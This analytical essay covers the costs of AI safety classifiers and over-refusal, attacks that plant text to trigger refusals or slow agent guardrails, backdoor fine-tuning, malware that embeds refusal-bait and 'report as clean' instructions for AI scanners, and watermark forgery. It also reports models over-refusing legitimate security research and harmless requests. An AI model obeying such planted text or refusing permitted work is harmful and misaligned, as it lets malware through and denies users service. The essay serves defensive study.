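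The final design also refused about 1.4 times as many requests as the one before it. That step mainly lowered Anthropic's costs. If the older design added about 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 classifiers did, the final one would add less than 1%. A cheap classifier can check all traffic, and the savings could also pay for a more careful second check.

The evidence on resistance to attack is weaker than the table suggests, because participants found only one serious flaw in the final design in about 198,000 attempts. At the older design's rate they would have found about four, but they could have found one or none by chance. Across the three newer designs they found 8 flaws in about 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. This is stronger evidence that the newer designs miss fewer attacks while blocking fewer requests, although the rewards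 and some of the questions changed between rounds.

Wrongful blocks may have fallen less for scientists than for other users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the check on internal activity flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In the final design, this check has slightly more than half the weight in second-stage decisions. The rate for chemists could therefore be much higher than the overall rate of 0.05%.

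Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of an attack. OpenAI's first stage, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, is a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology. If it does, a slower classifier that uses more compute examines it. Every biologist's request therefore gets the slower check, but no request is blocked merely for being about biology.

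Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers use the same two-stage design as the final system in the table, but they contributed to fallbacks in up to 5% of sessions, a figure that counts sessions rather than requests. The difference comes much more from how many subjects Anthropic decided to block than from the quality of the engineering.

### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

Campbell and colleagues list three standard tests for refusals of harmless requests. OR-Bench consists of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. FORTRESS measures both wrong refusals and successful jailbreaks, so a developer cannot improve one result at the expense of the other unnoticed. CyberSecEval 2 calculates a false refusal rate for invented cybersecurity exercises.

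Anthropic used OR-Bench to set the thresholds of its 2025 classifiers. The company allowed them to add up to 5 percentage points to the refusal rate on that benchmark, but only half a point on longer conversations from the public WildChat collection. The higher limit for OR-Bench makes sense because the benchmark contains the cases that are hardest to classify. For the same reason, its scores don't estimate how often ordinary users are refused. A score of 5% might correspond to far less than 1% of normal traffic, or to much more for someone whose job consists of the hard cases.

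Many tests also examine the model without the filters around it. The system card for Fable 5 reports very low rates of over-refusal on subjects such as the company's usage policy and users' wellbeing. In the same month, the classifiers blocked a large part of a science exam. Both results can be correct, because the refusal tests covered different subjects from the new classifiers. To find out what users experience, testers have to run the complete product with its classifiers on and include requests from the professions most likely to trigger them. They should also report answers from a fallback model separately, because if that weaker model answers well, an ordinary accuracy score will hide that the main model never received the question.

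Even a good benchmark becomes less informative once developers use it to adjust their systems. A classifier can learn to allow the harmless requests in a public test and still block similar ones that are worded differently. The competition data partly avoids this problem because students under attack aren't writing their requests for a test.

### Why small error rates matter for agents

A person who asks a chatbot ten questions a day may never see a wrong block. An AI agent can send hundreds of requests to a model in the course of one task, and each is another opportunity for the filter to make a mistake. If the chance of a wrong block is q for each request, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in n requests is

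1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 0.1% and 200 requests, this is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

| Wrong blocks per request | 20 requests | 200 requests | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% | 99% |

A filter that seems almost perfect in chat can therefore interrupt a large share of long agent tasks. If a developer lengthens an agent's tasks from 200 requests to 1,000, the filter needs a fifth of the error rate to keep the number of interruptions per task the same.

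Little can be inferred about the rate per request from Anthropic's session figure, because the launch post does not give the length of a session. If 5% of sessions involve a fallback, the formula gives a rate of about 0.26% per request when a typical session has 20 requests, and about 0.026% when it has 200.

In practice, a filter's errors cluster in certain tasks. An agent repairing a login system will mention passwords and security flaws throughout the task, while one formatting a spreadsheet may never do so. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of requests in sessions of 200, an average of one block for every five sessions. If the errors were independent, as the simple formula assumes, 18% of sessions would be affected. If the blocks come in groups of ten, only 2% are affected, but users in those sessions may be unable to finish the task. Trying again will not help them much, because whatever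 triggered the filter is part of the work.

Repeated checks also help the filter catch attackers. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model without protection tried to write working exploits for known flaws in the Chrome browser's code. With Fable 5's safeguards in place, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after 27 steps on average. Even a classifier with only a 10% chance of flagging each harmful step, independently of the others, would catch about 94% of attacks within 27 steps.

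A developer could use this to reduce wrong blocks in long sessions by requiring stronger evidence to block any single request and letting weak evidence add up over the session. An isolated mention of a password would then not trigger a block, but a sustained attempt to break into a system still would. The attacker would, however, receive help until the block. Waiting 27 steps may be acceptable when an attack takes hundreds of steps, but not when one answer is enough to cause the harm.

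## Does a detector give attackers a new target?

The wrong blocks described so far were accidents, but an attacker can also cause them on purpose. If a detector can halt a system, anyone who can trigger the detector can halt the system too, much as someone can empty a building by setting off its fire alarm.

A low false positive rate gives little protection against an attacker who triggers the filter on purpose. Developers measure the rate on ordinary traffic, which rarely contains text that triggers the filter, but an attacker can choose such text. A filter that wrongly blocks one ordinary request in 1,000 may block nearly every request to which an attacker has added that text.

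A wide safety margin probably makes it easier for an attacker to get harmless requests blocked. Suppose a harmless request scores 0.3 for danger. If the classifier blocks at 0.7, the attacker's text has to raise the score by 0.4. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.5 to catch disguised harmful requests, an increase of 0.2 is enough.

What an attacker gains by triggering a detector depends on what stops as a result. Blocking someone's requests denies that person a service, while halting a scan of the attacker's own files may let those files through. Forged watermarks exploit detectors similarly, by making them attribute text to an AI that did not write it.

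### Blocking other people's requests

In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) studied attackers who want an AI system to refuse another person's harmless requests. Many programs put each request into a template, a block of standard text stored in a settings file. The researchers assumed the attacker could add a short passage to the victim's template by exploiting a flaw in the program or tricking the victim into installing an altered template. Every request the victim sends then includes the passage.

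The team tested this on harmless everyday questions, programming problems, maths and reading exercises. The added passages were often only about 30 characters long and did not have to look dangerous to a person. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each model rejected when a passage was added. The ranges cover different versions of the attack.

| Model | Attacker has a copy of the model | Attacker can only send it requests |
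|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 83.5–98.8% | 51.3–86.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | Not tested | 15.5–52.7% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 12.0–15.5% |

Newer versions of Llama Guard were easier to exploit. Across seven settings in which the attacker had a copy of the model, the attack made the first version block an average of 76% of harmless requests and the third version 93%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers pay too little attention to false positives that attackers cause deliberately.

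GPT-4o was much less vulnerable. Passages developed against Llama Guard 3 caused only 0.7% of its requests to be blocked. The researchers suggest that its ability to reason protected it, but GPT-4o does not normally write out its reasoning before it answers, so something else, such as its size or training, may explain the result.

They also tested an attacker who tampers with the examples a company uses to fine-tune a model. After this tampering, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 2.3%. In another version, the attacker tried to make the model behave normally unless a request contained a particular innocent-looking sentence. GPT-3.5 refused 77.8% of requests containing the sentence, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%.

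Two existing defences against jailbreaks reduced the success of the added passages to around 40%, but they left the safeguard catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests and flagging more than 10% of harmless ones. In the hypothetical service with 10 million requests, that would mean about a million wrong blocks even without an attack, up from 50,000. Most operators would be better off tolerating occasional attacks.

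Zhang and colleagues instead recommend ordinary protection against phishing and software flaws, and a manual check of the template when many requests fail. This advice reflects the attack's main limit, that the attacker must first get into the victim's software. Someone with that access could often do worse than block requests, but blocking is harder to notice because it looks like a normal refusal. For example, a biologist whose request Fable 5 refused in June 2026 would have had little reason to suspect sabotage.

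### Slowing down an agent's guardrail

An attacker doesn't need to break into the victim's software to target an AI agent, because agents read web pages, files and messages written by strangers. Many developers put a guardrail between the agent and its next action. This is often a second language model. The agent has to wait while this model reads what the agent has seen and plans to do, writes an analysis, and then allows or blocks the action.

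In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether text planted in a document could lengthen a guardrail's analysis. Across eight models, including the one on which they developed the attack, the planted text made the analysis 13 to 63 times as long as the analysis of a harmless input of the same size. The team also tried six earlier methods of wasting a language model's computing time on one of these guardrails, and they lengthened the analysis by at most 20%. The attack wastes the operator's time and money even if the guardrail eventually reaches the right verdict.

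The delay can spread to agents that never read the document. When several agents shared one guardrail, a single check took more than 12 minutes. Other agents waited for 113 to 146 seconds, and the system completed 23.3% less work in a given time. The longest delay in the study was 148 times the normal one, but the average for text planted in the same place was 8 times. On average, planted text increased the guardrail's output about 12 times in healthcare tasks, but only 1.3 times in legal ones.

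A planted file can affect a shared software project until someone removes it, because each developer's agent may read it again. Zhou and colleagues estimate that one such file would increase the guardrail's total time on a 15-step programming task from 138 seconds to more than 59 minutes. They seem to have multiplied the normal time by the average increase in the length of the model's reasoning, so they may not have measured a delay that long. The planted text also caused false positives. The agent rated some legitimate actions as high-risk, which it never did without the text.

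An operator can limit how long the guardrail may take, but must then decide whether to allow or block an action when its check times out. The researchers tried both options on ten tasks in an online shop, with a limit of 30 seconds. Without an attack, the agent completed five tasks. When the system allowed actions whose checks had timed out, the agent completed six. In one of them, it submitted a payment after 10 checks had timed out in 11 steps. When the system blocked such actions instead, it stopped 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks. With so few tasks, a difference of one or two may be chance, but the timeouts clearly left many actions unchecked or blocked.

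Zhou and colleagues argue that the attacker wins whichever rule the operator chooses. That is true if the same rule applies to every action. An operator could instead let the agent continue searching after a timeout but require a person to approve any payment.

A timeout is also evidence of an attack. Suppose a guardrail makes a million checks, 1,000 of which involve planted text, and times out on 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. Planted text then causes 900 timeouts and other things cause 999, so planted text accounts for 47% of the timeouts but only 0.1% of the checks. The agent could therefore discard the document that caused the delay and carry on with the others. Giving each agent its own allowance of guardrail time would stop one document from delaying the other agents.

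Filtering out planted instructions and switching to a more capable model both look less promising. A standard filter rated the attack text less than 0.1% likely to be an attack. The researchers also warn that more capable models may produce even longer analyses because they follow the planted text more faithfully, though their own results on this are mixed. In the shopping test, the same text increased the delay 27.6 times with GPT-4o-mini but only 6.9 times with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length.

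Guardrails that give short answers may be safer. ShieldAgent, which checks agents that control a desktop computer, writes a brief analysis and then a verdict. The researchers made it about 14 times slower, but only by forcing it to continue past the point where it would normally stop, which someone who can only plant text in a document can't do. However, a guardrail with less room for analysis may miss attacks that are hard to recognise.

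These experiments used small or older models, and the team could not measure the guardrails in commercial coding agents because those products don't show the guardrail's output. The experiments therefore show that the design has a weakness, but not how badly it affects the products people use now.

### Malware that AI scanners may refuse to read

Attackers have already tried to exploit refusals outside the lab. In June 2026, they uploaded malicious packages to PyPI, a public library of Python software. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that the security company Socket found 37 malicious files across 19 packages, then another 23 malicious package versions. The malware, which Socket named Hades, steals passwords and access keys from programmers. Many of the packages were for biologists or AI developers.

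One of the malicious files began with fake instructions and a request for dangerous help. The computer ignores this text when it runs the program, but an AI scanner might refuse to continue and never reach the malicious code. According to Socket, as quoted in LeMagIT's *Chaîne logistique du logiciel*, the text targeted scanners that pass the start of a file to a language model without clearly marking it as untrusted.

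In August, the security company ESET found a similar passage in malware used against a target in Ukraine. ESET sees the passage as a sign that the attackers expected their target to use AI in its defences. ESET's *GuardBreaker* attributes the malware to UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia. The passage was in a script meant to install a program the group uses to deliver more malware. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, the group usually attacks transport and energy organisations and passes some victims on to hackers linked to Russian military intelligence.

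There is no public evidence that either passage caused a scanner in real use to let malware through. ESET describes what the attackers intended but doesn't report that it worked. For the packages, the only reported success is an informal test in Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*. A user of the social network X asked Anthropic's Fable to scan the file, and the system paused the chat. The article calls this "by no means scientific" and says the technique will probably have limited effect. Fable's filters were unusually strict, and the user could see that the scan had stopped. An automatic scanner would let the malware through only if it treated a missing answer as a clean result.

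Other tools could still find the packages. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* claims that the company, which sells security software, quarantined six packages from the campaign within 30 minutes of their publication. The attackers had uploaded them with an unusual program, which was itself a warning sign. However, researchers can report only the malware that someone has found, so if the technique worked perfectly somewhere else, it might still be undiscovered.

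Attackers are also trying related methods. ESET mentions a package that contained so much repeated text that a model might reach its input limit before it got to the malicious code. Another package included an instruction telling the model to report it as clean. Attackers have good reason to expect models to refuse to analyse malware, since the models in the student competition study often did.

### Whether a refusal reveals a weakness in code

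Refusals may also help people who look for flaws in software. In October 2026, CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* claimed that when a guardrail stops a model from helping an attacker, the refusal can point to a problem that defenders can fix. The company calls this "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery". CrowdStrike sells security products and may benefit from promoting the method, so the claim needs independent testing.

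The idea is plausible. A model may refuse to continue because it has detected exploitable code. If it reviews 99 files and refuses the hundredth, a programmer has a reason to look at that file first.

But models also refuse for many other reasons. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the internet company's tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. The model sometimes resisted legitimate security research, even though this version lacked the extra safeguards of Anthropic's public models. The study by Campbell and colleagues suggests that a refusal may also reflect how someone asked more than it reflects the code.

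Suppose 50 of 1,000 files contain a serious flaw, and a model refuses to analyse 30% of the flawed files and 10% of the others. It will refuse 15 flawed files and 95 sound ones, so about 14% of the refused files have a flaw, compared with 5% of all files. The refusals would help a team decide which files to check first, but a team that checked only those files would miss 35 of the 50 flawed ones.

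Attackers can see refusals too. If refusals reliably indicate weak code, they could show attackers which parts of a program are vulnerable even when the model won't explain the weakness, much as a filter can reveal training data by refusing to repeat it. Defenders have an advantage when their code is private, but anyone can submit open-source code to a model. A filter that blocked all requests of a certain type would reveal less about the code, but it would also block more legitimate requests.

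### Making a false alarm less useful

The operator of a malware scanner can treat a refusal as an alarm and hold the file for another check. An attacker who adds text to cause refusals then makes the malware easier to spot. Suppose a scanner reads a million files, of which 100 are malicious, and half of the malicious files contain text that makes it refuse. If it also refuses 0.1% of the harmless files, it will refuse about 1,050 files, including 50 malicious ones. A refused file is nearly 500 times as likely to be malicious as an average file, although 95% of the refused files are still harmless.

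This works only if the second check can handle the number of files. Someone could upload thousands of harmless files with the same text to keep the analysts busy. If the operator deleted refused files automatically, an attacker could also add the text to someone else's project and get that project removed. The attack would then block legitimate users, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

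Developers can also try to separate data from instructions. WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) advises them to present a file's contents to the model as evidence to examine, which should make the model less likely to treat a request inside the file as coming from its user. However, ESET points out that today's language models have no dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content, so labeling the contents as evidence can't guarantee that the model will treat them that way.

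Labels may not help at all if a separate safety classifier scans everything the model receives, because the classifier may react to alarming words even when the model correctly identifies them as part of malware. Checking the request and answer together might work better, because a report that a file contains malware doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Separation is also weak protection against the delays that Zhou and colleagues produced, since the guardrail's task is to analyse untrusted content.

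Most of the security companies recommend using several kinds of analysis. WinBuzzer quotes Socket as saying that the text in the packages is "not a magical bypass against static detection", which examines code without running it. Static tools can search for known patterns or for scrambled sections that may hide something. Analysts can also run a program in a sandbox and watch what it does. Each method has weaknesses. For example, Tom's Hardware reports that the new malware can erase itself if it detects a sandbox. ESET's Juraj Janosik told Help Net Security that some of these other methods may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells tools that use such methods, but the evidence from the June packages supports him.

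Adding detection tools makes it harder for malware to get through but easier to get a harmless file blocked. Suppose three tools each miss 20% of malicious files and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, with independent errors. If a flag from any tool blocks a file, only 0.8% of the malicious files get through, but about 3% of the harmless ones are blocked. An attacker who wants a harmless file blocked needs to fool only whichever tool is easiest to fool. Requiring two flags would make that harder, but about 10% of the malicious files would then get through.

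### Whether the detector still closes more than it opens

In malware analysis, whether an AI scanner can leave defenders worse off depends mainly on what it replaced. If it works alongside their other tools and a refusal never clears a file, text planted to make it refuse can at most reduce their protection to what they had before they bought it. They are worse off if they dropped the other tools to pay for the scanner, or if their software treats a file without a verdict as safe.

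A guardrail that allows actions after a timeout leaves the agent about as exposed during those steps as having no guardrail. The owner may still be worse off, because people who trust a guardrail may give the agent access to money or passwords they would otherwise withhold. If the guardrail blocks those actions instead, an attacker who might have stolen money can only delay the agent. Blocking makes sense for an agent that makes payments, but the interruptions may outweigh the benefits for one that summarises public web pages and has no access to anything sensitive.

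Filters on chatbot requests probably prevent more harm than they make possible, at least where the harm would be severe. To turn such a filter against another user, an attacker usually has to tamper with that person's software or with the model's training, and GPT-4o mostly resisted both methods when Zhang and colleagues tried them. The balance is less favourable when a single alarm has lasting consequences, such as a closed account or the removal of a software package. An attacker then has to trigger the detector only once, and the victim may spend days getting the decision reversed.

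## What do watermarks and AI-text detectors cost writers and readers?

Teachers, editors and platforms can use watermarks and AI-text detectors to identify text that an AI probably helped to write. These tools don't block the text themselves, but the writer may then have to prove otherwise. Watermarks can also change the text, which affects readers who never run a detector. These effects became a public issue in August 2026, when Anthropic announced that, to comply with European law, it would watermark everything its new models write.

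### How a key marks a text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) showed how to hide a signal in these choices.

Before the model generates each token, the software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token, and the model chooses as usual. The lists change with every token, so the watermark doesn't consistently favour particular words that a reader could notice.

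The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to recreate the lists for each token in a text and counts the green ones. Someone who doesn't know the lists will pick green tokens about as often as chance predicts, so a large excess is evidence of the watermark. The detector measures the excess with

z = (g − γT)/√(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list.

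Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each token, and the detector counts 130 green tokens. In an unmarked text, 100 would be expected by chance, so z = 30/√50, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high. If a text of only 50 tokens had the same 65% share of green tokens, z would be about 2.1, which is too weak to support an accusation.

With a threshold of z = 4, the detector should wrongly flag about 3 in every 100,000 texts that have no watermark. If a university checked essays this way, the share of its flags that were wrong would also depend on how many essays were watermarked. In one test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a small model to generate watermarked texts of 200 tokens. On average, about 160 of the tokens were green, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts.

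The low false positive rate depends on the strict threshold and on each token being separate evidence, but repeated phrases don't provide separate evidence. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a person who writes the name 40 times adds 40 green tokens. The detector can avoid this mistake by counting each pair of tokens only once. Error rates can also be much higher in practice. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) reports that watermark detectors wrongly flagged between 4% and 10% of unmarked text in tests on chatbot answers.

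### Where the text gets worse

The simplest version of the method forbids red tokens altogether, so half the time the model can't write "Obama" after "Barack". Adding a bonus to green tokens instead avoids most such errors, because a small bonus affects which of several equally good words the model picks but rarely changes its choice when one word is almost certain.

The table shows this for two simplified cases. In one, a green word and a red word are equally likely. In the other, the right word is red and has a 99.9% probability, while all the alternatives are green and wrong.

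| Bonus (δ) | Model picks the green word when both are equally likely | Model picks a wrong word when the right one is red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 99% | 13% |

A larger bonus for green words makes the watermark easier to detect, but it also causes more mistakes where only one word is right. Code and factual answers contain many such places. These places also give the detector less evidence, because the model can't favour green words when it has only one reasonable choice.

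Short texts have a similar problem. To reach z = 4, a text of 200 tokens needs about 64% green tokens, but a text of 50 needs 78%, which requires a larger bonus. This fits the reply that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, gave to critics. According to *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026), she said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that her group and the major providers had discussed a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

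For longer texts, however, Verma and colleagues cite earlier studies in which watermarks reduced models' accuracy on various tasks by 10–20%. The loss depends on the watermarking scheme and its strength, so a particular commercial watermark could reduce accuracy by more or less.

### Watermarks that keep the average odds

Some schemes use the key only to supply the randomness the model already needs. Averaged over all possible keys, each word keeps exactly the probability the model gave it. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which can work this way. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text.

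SynthID-Text picks each token by a tournament. It uses a watermarking key and the previous four tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a random score of 0 or 1. Suppose the model has written "The weather was cold and" and gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. The software draws two candidates according to those probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random.

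- If only "overcast" scores 1, it wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its chance is 84%.
- If only "grey" scores 1, "overcast" wins only when both candidates are "overcast", so its chance is 36%.
- If the scores are equal, its chance stays at 60%.

The average is 60%, the same as without a watermark. But the winning word has a score of 1 about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a word chosen without the key. The detector looks for that excess. Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds with different scores in most of their experiments, which gives more evidence per token.

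Drawing three candidates instead of two makes the watermark stronger, because the winner scores 1 about 68% of the time. But the average chance of "overcast" falls to 58.8%, so the text is no longer quite what the model would have written. Dathathri and colleagues offer this kind of setting for when detection matters more than quality.

In the best-known objection to Claude's watermark, *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, Gruber (2026) argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a tool that picks words for any reason other than quality makes the writing worse. This is a fair criticism of a scheme that makes arbitrary words more likely, but it is weaker against one that preserves the average odds, because an unmarked model also chooses between "overcast" and "grey" at random. A writer who wants the most likely word every time would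 have to turn off that randomness, which would leave no random choices to carry the watermark.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says its method changes only the source of the randomness and reports that internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but it gives no figures. Tom's Guide's *Claude is watermarking every response* quotes Alexander Cui, head of research at GPTZero, which sells a rival way of detecting AI text. He thinks quality does "subtly decrease", but that most users are unlikely to notice.

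The best evidence on whether watermarks make answers worse comes from a Google trial covering nearly 20 million responses from the Gemini chatbot. Dathathri and colleagues compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked answers and found no statistically significant difference. In a separate study, human raters who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

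This makes a large loss for the average user very unlikely, but overall ratings would barely change if one uncommon kind of writing, such as poetry, got worse.

Dathathri and colleagues also acknowledge that watermarking makes different responses somewhat more alike, which ratings of single answers would miss. When the same four tokens come up again, the key makes the same next words more likely. Someone who asks for 20 advertising slogans may therefore get less variety, even if each slogan is as good as an unwatermarked one. Watermarks with stronger guarantees can reduce this effect, but they are harder to detect and take more computation.

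### Effects on refusals and truthfulness

Verma and colleagues tested whether a watermark makes chatbots less truthful or changes which requests they refuse. They mainly used four small open models and compared the green-list method with Gumbel, a scheme that preserves each word's probability on average.

All four models answered TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, less truthfully when their output was watermarked. The green-list method reduced truthfulness more than Gumbel did. Another language model graded the answers, so the exact scores depend partly on its judgment.

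Watermarking's effect on refusals varied by model. Phi-3-Mini refused more harmless requests, with reported increases of 14.2% under the green-list method and 43.5% under Gumbel. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests but gave more unsafe answers, by 1.2% and 3.9% respectively. An operator who measured only unsafe answers would have thought the watermark made Phi-3-Mini safer, when it had mostly made the model more likely to refuse requests.

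The green-list result is easy to explain because the lists ignore meaning. A word needed for a refusal may be red while a word that starts a harmful answer is green. The Gumbel result is more surprising because that scheme should not change the average refusal rate.

But the guarantee is an average over all keys, and a provider may use only one. Suppose a model would begin its answers to 1,000 borderline requests with "Sorry" 30% of the time. Without a watermark, it would refuse about 300. If the same few tokens precede every answer, the key could produce the same random number each time, and the model would refuse all 1,000 requests or none. The average over all keys would still be 30%. Verma and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they argue that limiting the randomness changes which answers users get.

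Their remedy is to generate two to four watermarked answers and have a separate model pick the best. This restored truthfulness and the balance of refusals to about the level of the unmarked models, and hardly affected detection. But it requires generating two to four times as much text, and they had to change the Gumbel scheme so that it no longer preserves the odds exactly. Picking the best of several answers would presumably improve an unmarked model too, so the method compensates for the watermark's damage but doesn't show that the watermark has become harmless.

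The tested models had at most 27 billion parameters and are now old. Most tests also used more randomness than many products do, and the effects were smaller when randomness was lower. On safety, larger models were less sensitive to the green-list watermark but more sensitive to the Gumbel one. The results are a good reason to test refusals before and after adding a watermark, but they can't show what happened to Claude or Gemini.

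Outsiders can hardly run that test, because it requires the same model without its watermark, which only the provider has (Desyatirikov, 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test*). Desyatirikov tried the simpler task of confirming that Claude Fable 5.1 had a watermark at all, but a published test found nothing in ten attempts. He showed on another model that such a test can miss a working watermark if the software doesn't mark text that follows a phrase copied from the prompt.

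His redesigned test asked the model to write out a long number and then choose a fruit. Fable's choice of fruit depended on the number, while the choices of two presumably unmarked Claude models did not. But Fable refused 44% of these harmless requests, and more often for some numbers than for others. Under the rules he had set beforehand, these refusals made the result inconclusive, so one defence had interfered with checking another. After Anthropic began marking the other two models, one of them showed the same kind of pattern, which suggests that he had probably found the watermark.

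### Forged marks

A watermark is supposed to show where a text came from, so someone may want to forge one to misattribute a text. A forger who learned enough about which words the watermark key makes more likely could write dangerous medical advice that a company's own detector would attribute to its well-known chatbot. The company would then have to explain the false match.

The forger would need only partial knowledge. In the 200-token example, someone who knew which suitable words were green at 30% of the positions and guessed at the rest would produce about 65% green tokens, enough to pass the threshold.

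Raising the threshold would make forgery harder, but the detector would then miss more real marks, especially in edited texts. Developers want watermarks to survive editing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a marked text of 1,000 tokens in which an attacker who knows the lists changes 200. Each change can turn at most two tokens from green to red, so at least 600 stay green and z is still about 6.3.

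The same robustness allows another kind of forgery that doesn't require the key, because a watermark that survives small edits can't also show that nobody made any. If someone changes "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a real chatbot answer, almost all the marked words are still there. The detector would correctly find a watermark, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the chatbot had recommended ten times the dose.

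A digital signature is harder to forge than a watermark but easier to remove. Anthropic attaches signed records called Content Credentials to the image files Claude produces. Any tool that supports the standard can check the signature, which is good evidence because no one can produce a valid one without the company's signing key. But the record is separate from the picture, so taking a screenshot removes it.

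Keeping the detector private makes forgery harder, because forgers can't check whether an attempt has worked, but it also prevents writers from checking their own text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, by December 2026 regulators, police, the media, researchers, educational organisations and some businesses could apply to use the company's text detector. The list does not include individual writers, so a university might run a check that the student it accuses cannot repeat.

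### Detectors that judge by style

Most AI-text detectors look for features that are common in AI writing, such as predictable wording, because the companies that make them don't have the keys needed to check for watermarks. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each next word. People also write predictable text, particularly when they have a limited vocabulary or follow a strict format.

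In a 2023 study reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors misclassified more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on the American ones. The TOEFL essays that all seven got wrong had especially low perplexity, which means their wording was easy for a language model to predict.

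The team then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays sound more like the work of a native speaker, and the detectors flagged far fewer of them. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more. A student could therefore avoid a false accusation by having ChatGPT reword an essay they had written themselves. Cheating was also easy to hide. After ChatGPT rewrote its own admissions essays in more literary language, detection rates that had been as high as 100% fell to 13% or less.

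According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, responded that its own results showed a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. That may be true of Turnitin's detector, which could behave differently from the seven that Liang and colleagues tested, but it helps students only if teachers don't run the detector on shorter texts.

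*Style as a Confound* (2026) raises a different objection, that non-native writers may get higher detector scores because of their subject, field conventions or personal habits rather than their command of English. A TOEFL essay and an American school essay differ in all these ways. The study therefore compares original and edited versions of the same academic texts to keep the author and content constant. The rewriting experiment by Liang and colleagues partly answers the objection, since changing an essay's wording was enough to change the verdict. But ChatGPT may have altered more than the vocabulary, so that experiment doesn't isolate language skill either.

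Detectors can mistake formal writing for AI text, whoever wrote it. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites research in which literature reviews were especially likely to cause false positives, and a study of medical informatics that found false-positive rates of up to 8% for some types of journal. The 2026 study of autistic writers describes anecdotal evidence that both people and software mistake their style for AI.

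Recent false positive rates also depend heavily on how the user reads the verdict. For GPTZero, the rate on admissions essays written before ChatGPT differed tenfold depending on that reading. A single false positive rate is therefore of little use to a school unless it comes with the threshold, the length of the texts and the kind of writer.

A detector's false flags, like a filter's mistaken blocks, tend to fall on the same people repeatedly. A student whose style resembles a chatbot's may get several, while one with a varied vocabulary may never get any. Repeated flags put the student in more trouble because a teacher may treat them as independent evidence when they all have the same cause.

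A watermark's key assigns scores to words without regard to style, so non-native writers who use no AI are no more likely than anyone else to match the watermark by accident. This is an advantage over detectors that guess from style, provided the watermark detector handles repeated phrases properly.

### When people's own writing carries a mark

A watermark can burden some people more than others even if its error rates are the same for everyone, because some people have more reason to use AI for help with language. Business Standard's *Much deserved or threatening?* quotes a LinkedIn user who complained that a person could write every word, ask Claude to fix a comma and end up with a text marked as AI-generated.

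Anthropic replies that the watermark attaches only to words Claude chooses, so light proofreading usually leaves too little to detect. The green-list formula supports this. One example assumes a 1,000-token text in which 80% of the tokens an AI chooses are green, as in the test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, compared with half of the writer's own.

| Tokens the AI chose | Green tokens expected | z |
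|---|---|---|
| 50 | 515 | 0.9 |
| 210 | 563 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 650 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 19.0 |

Fixing commas would not come close to the threshold, but rewriting about a fifth of the text would reach it. Claude's threshold may differ because Claude uses another method and Anthropic has not disclosed the settings.

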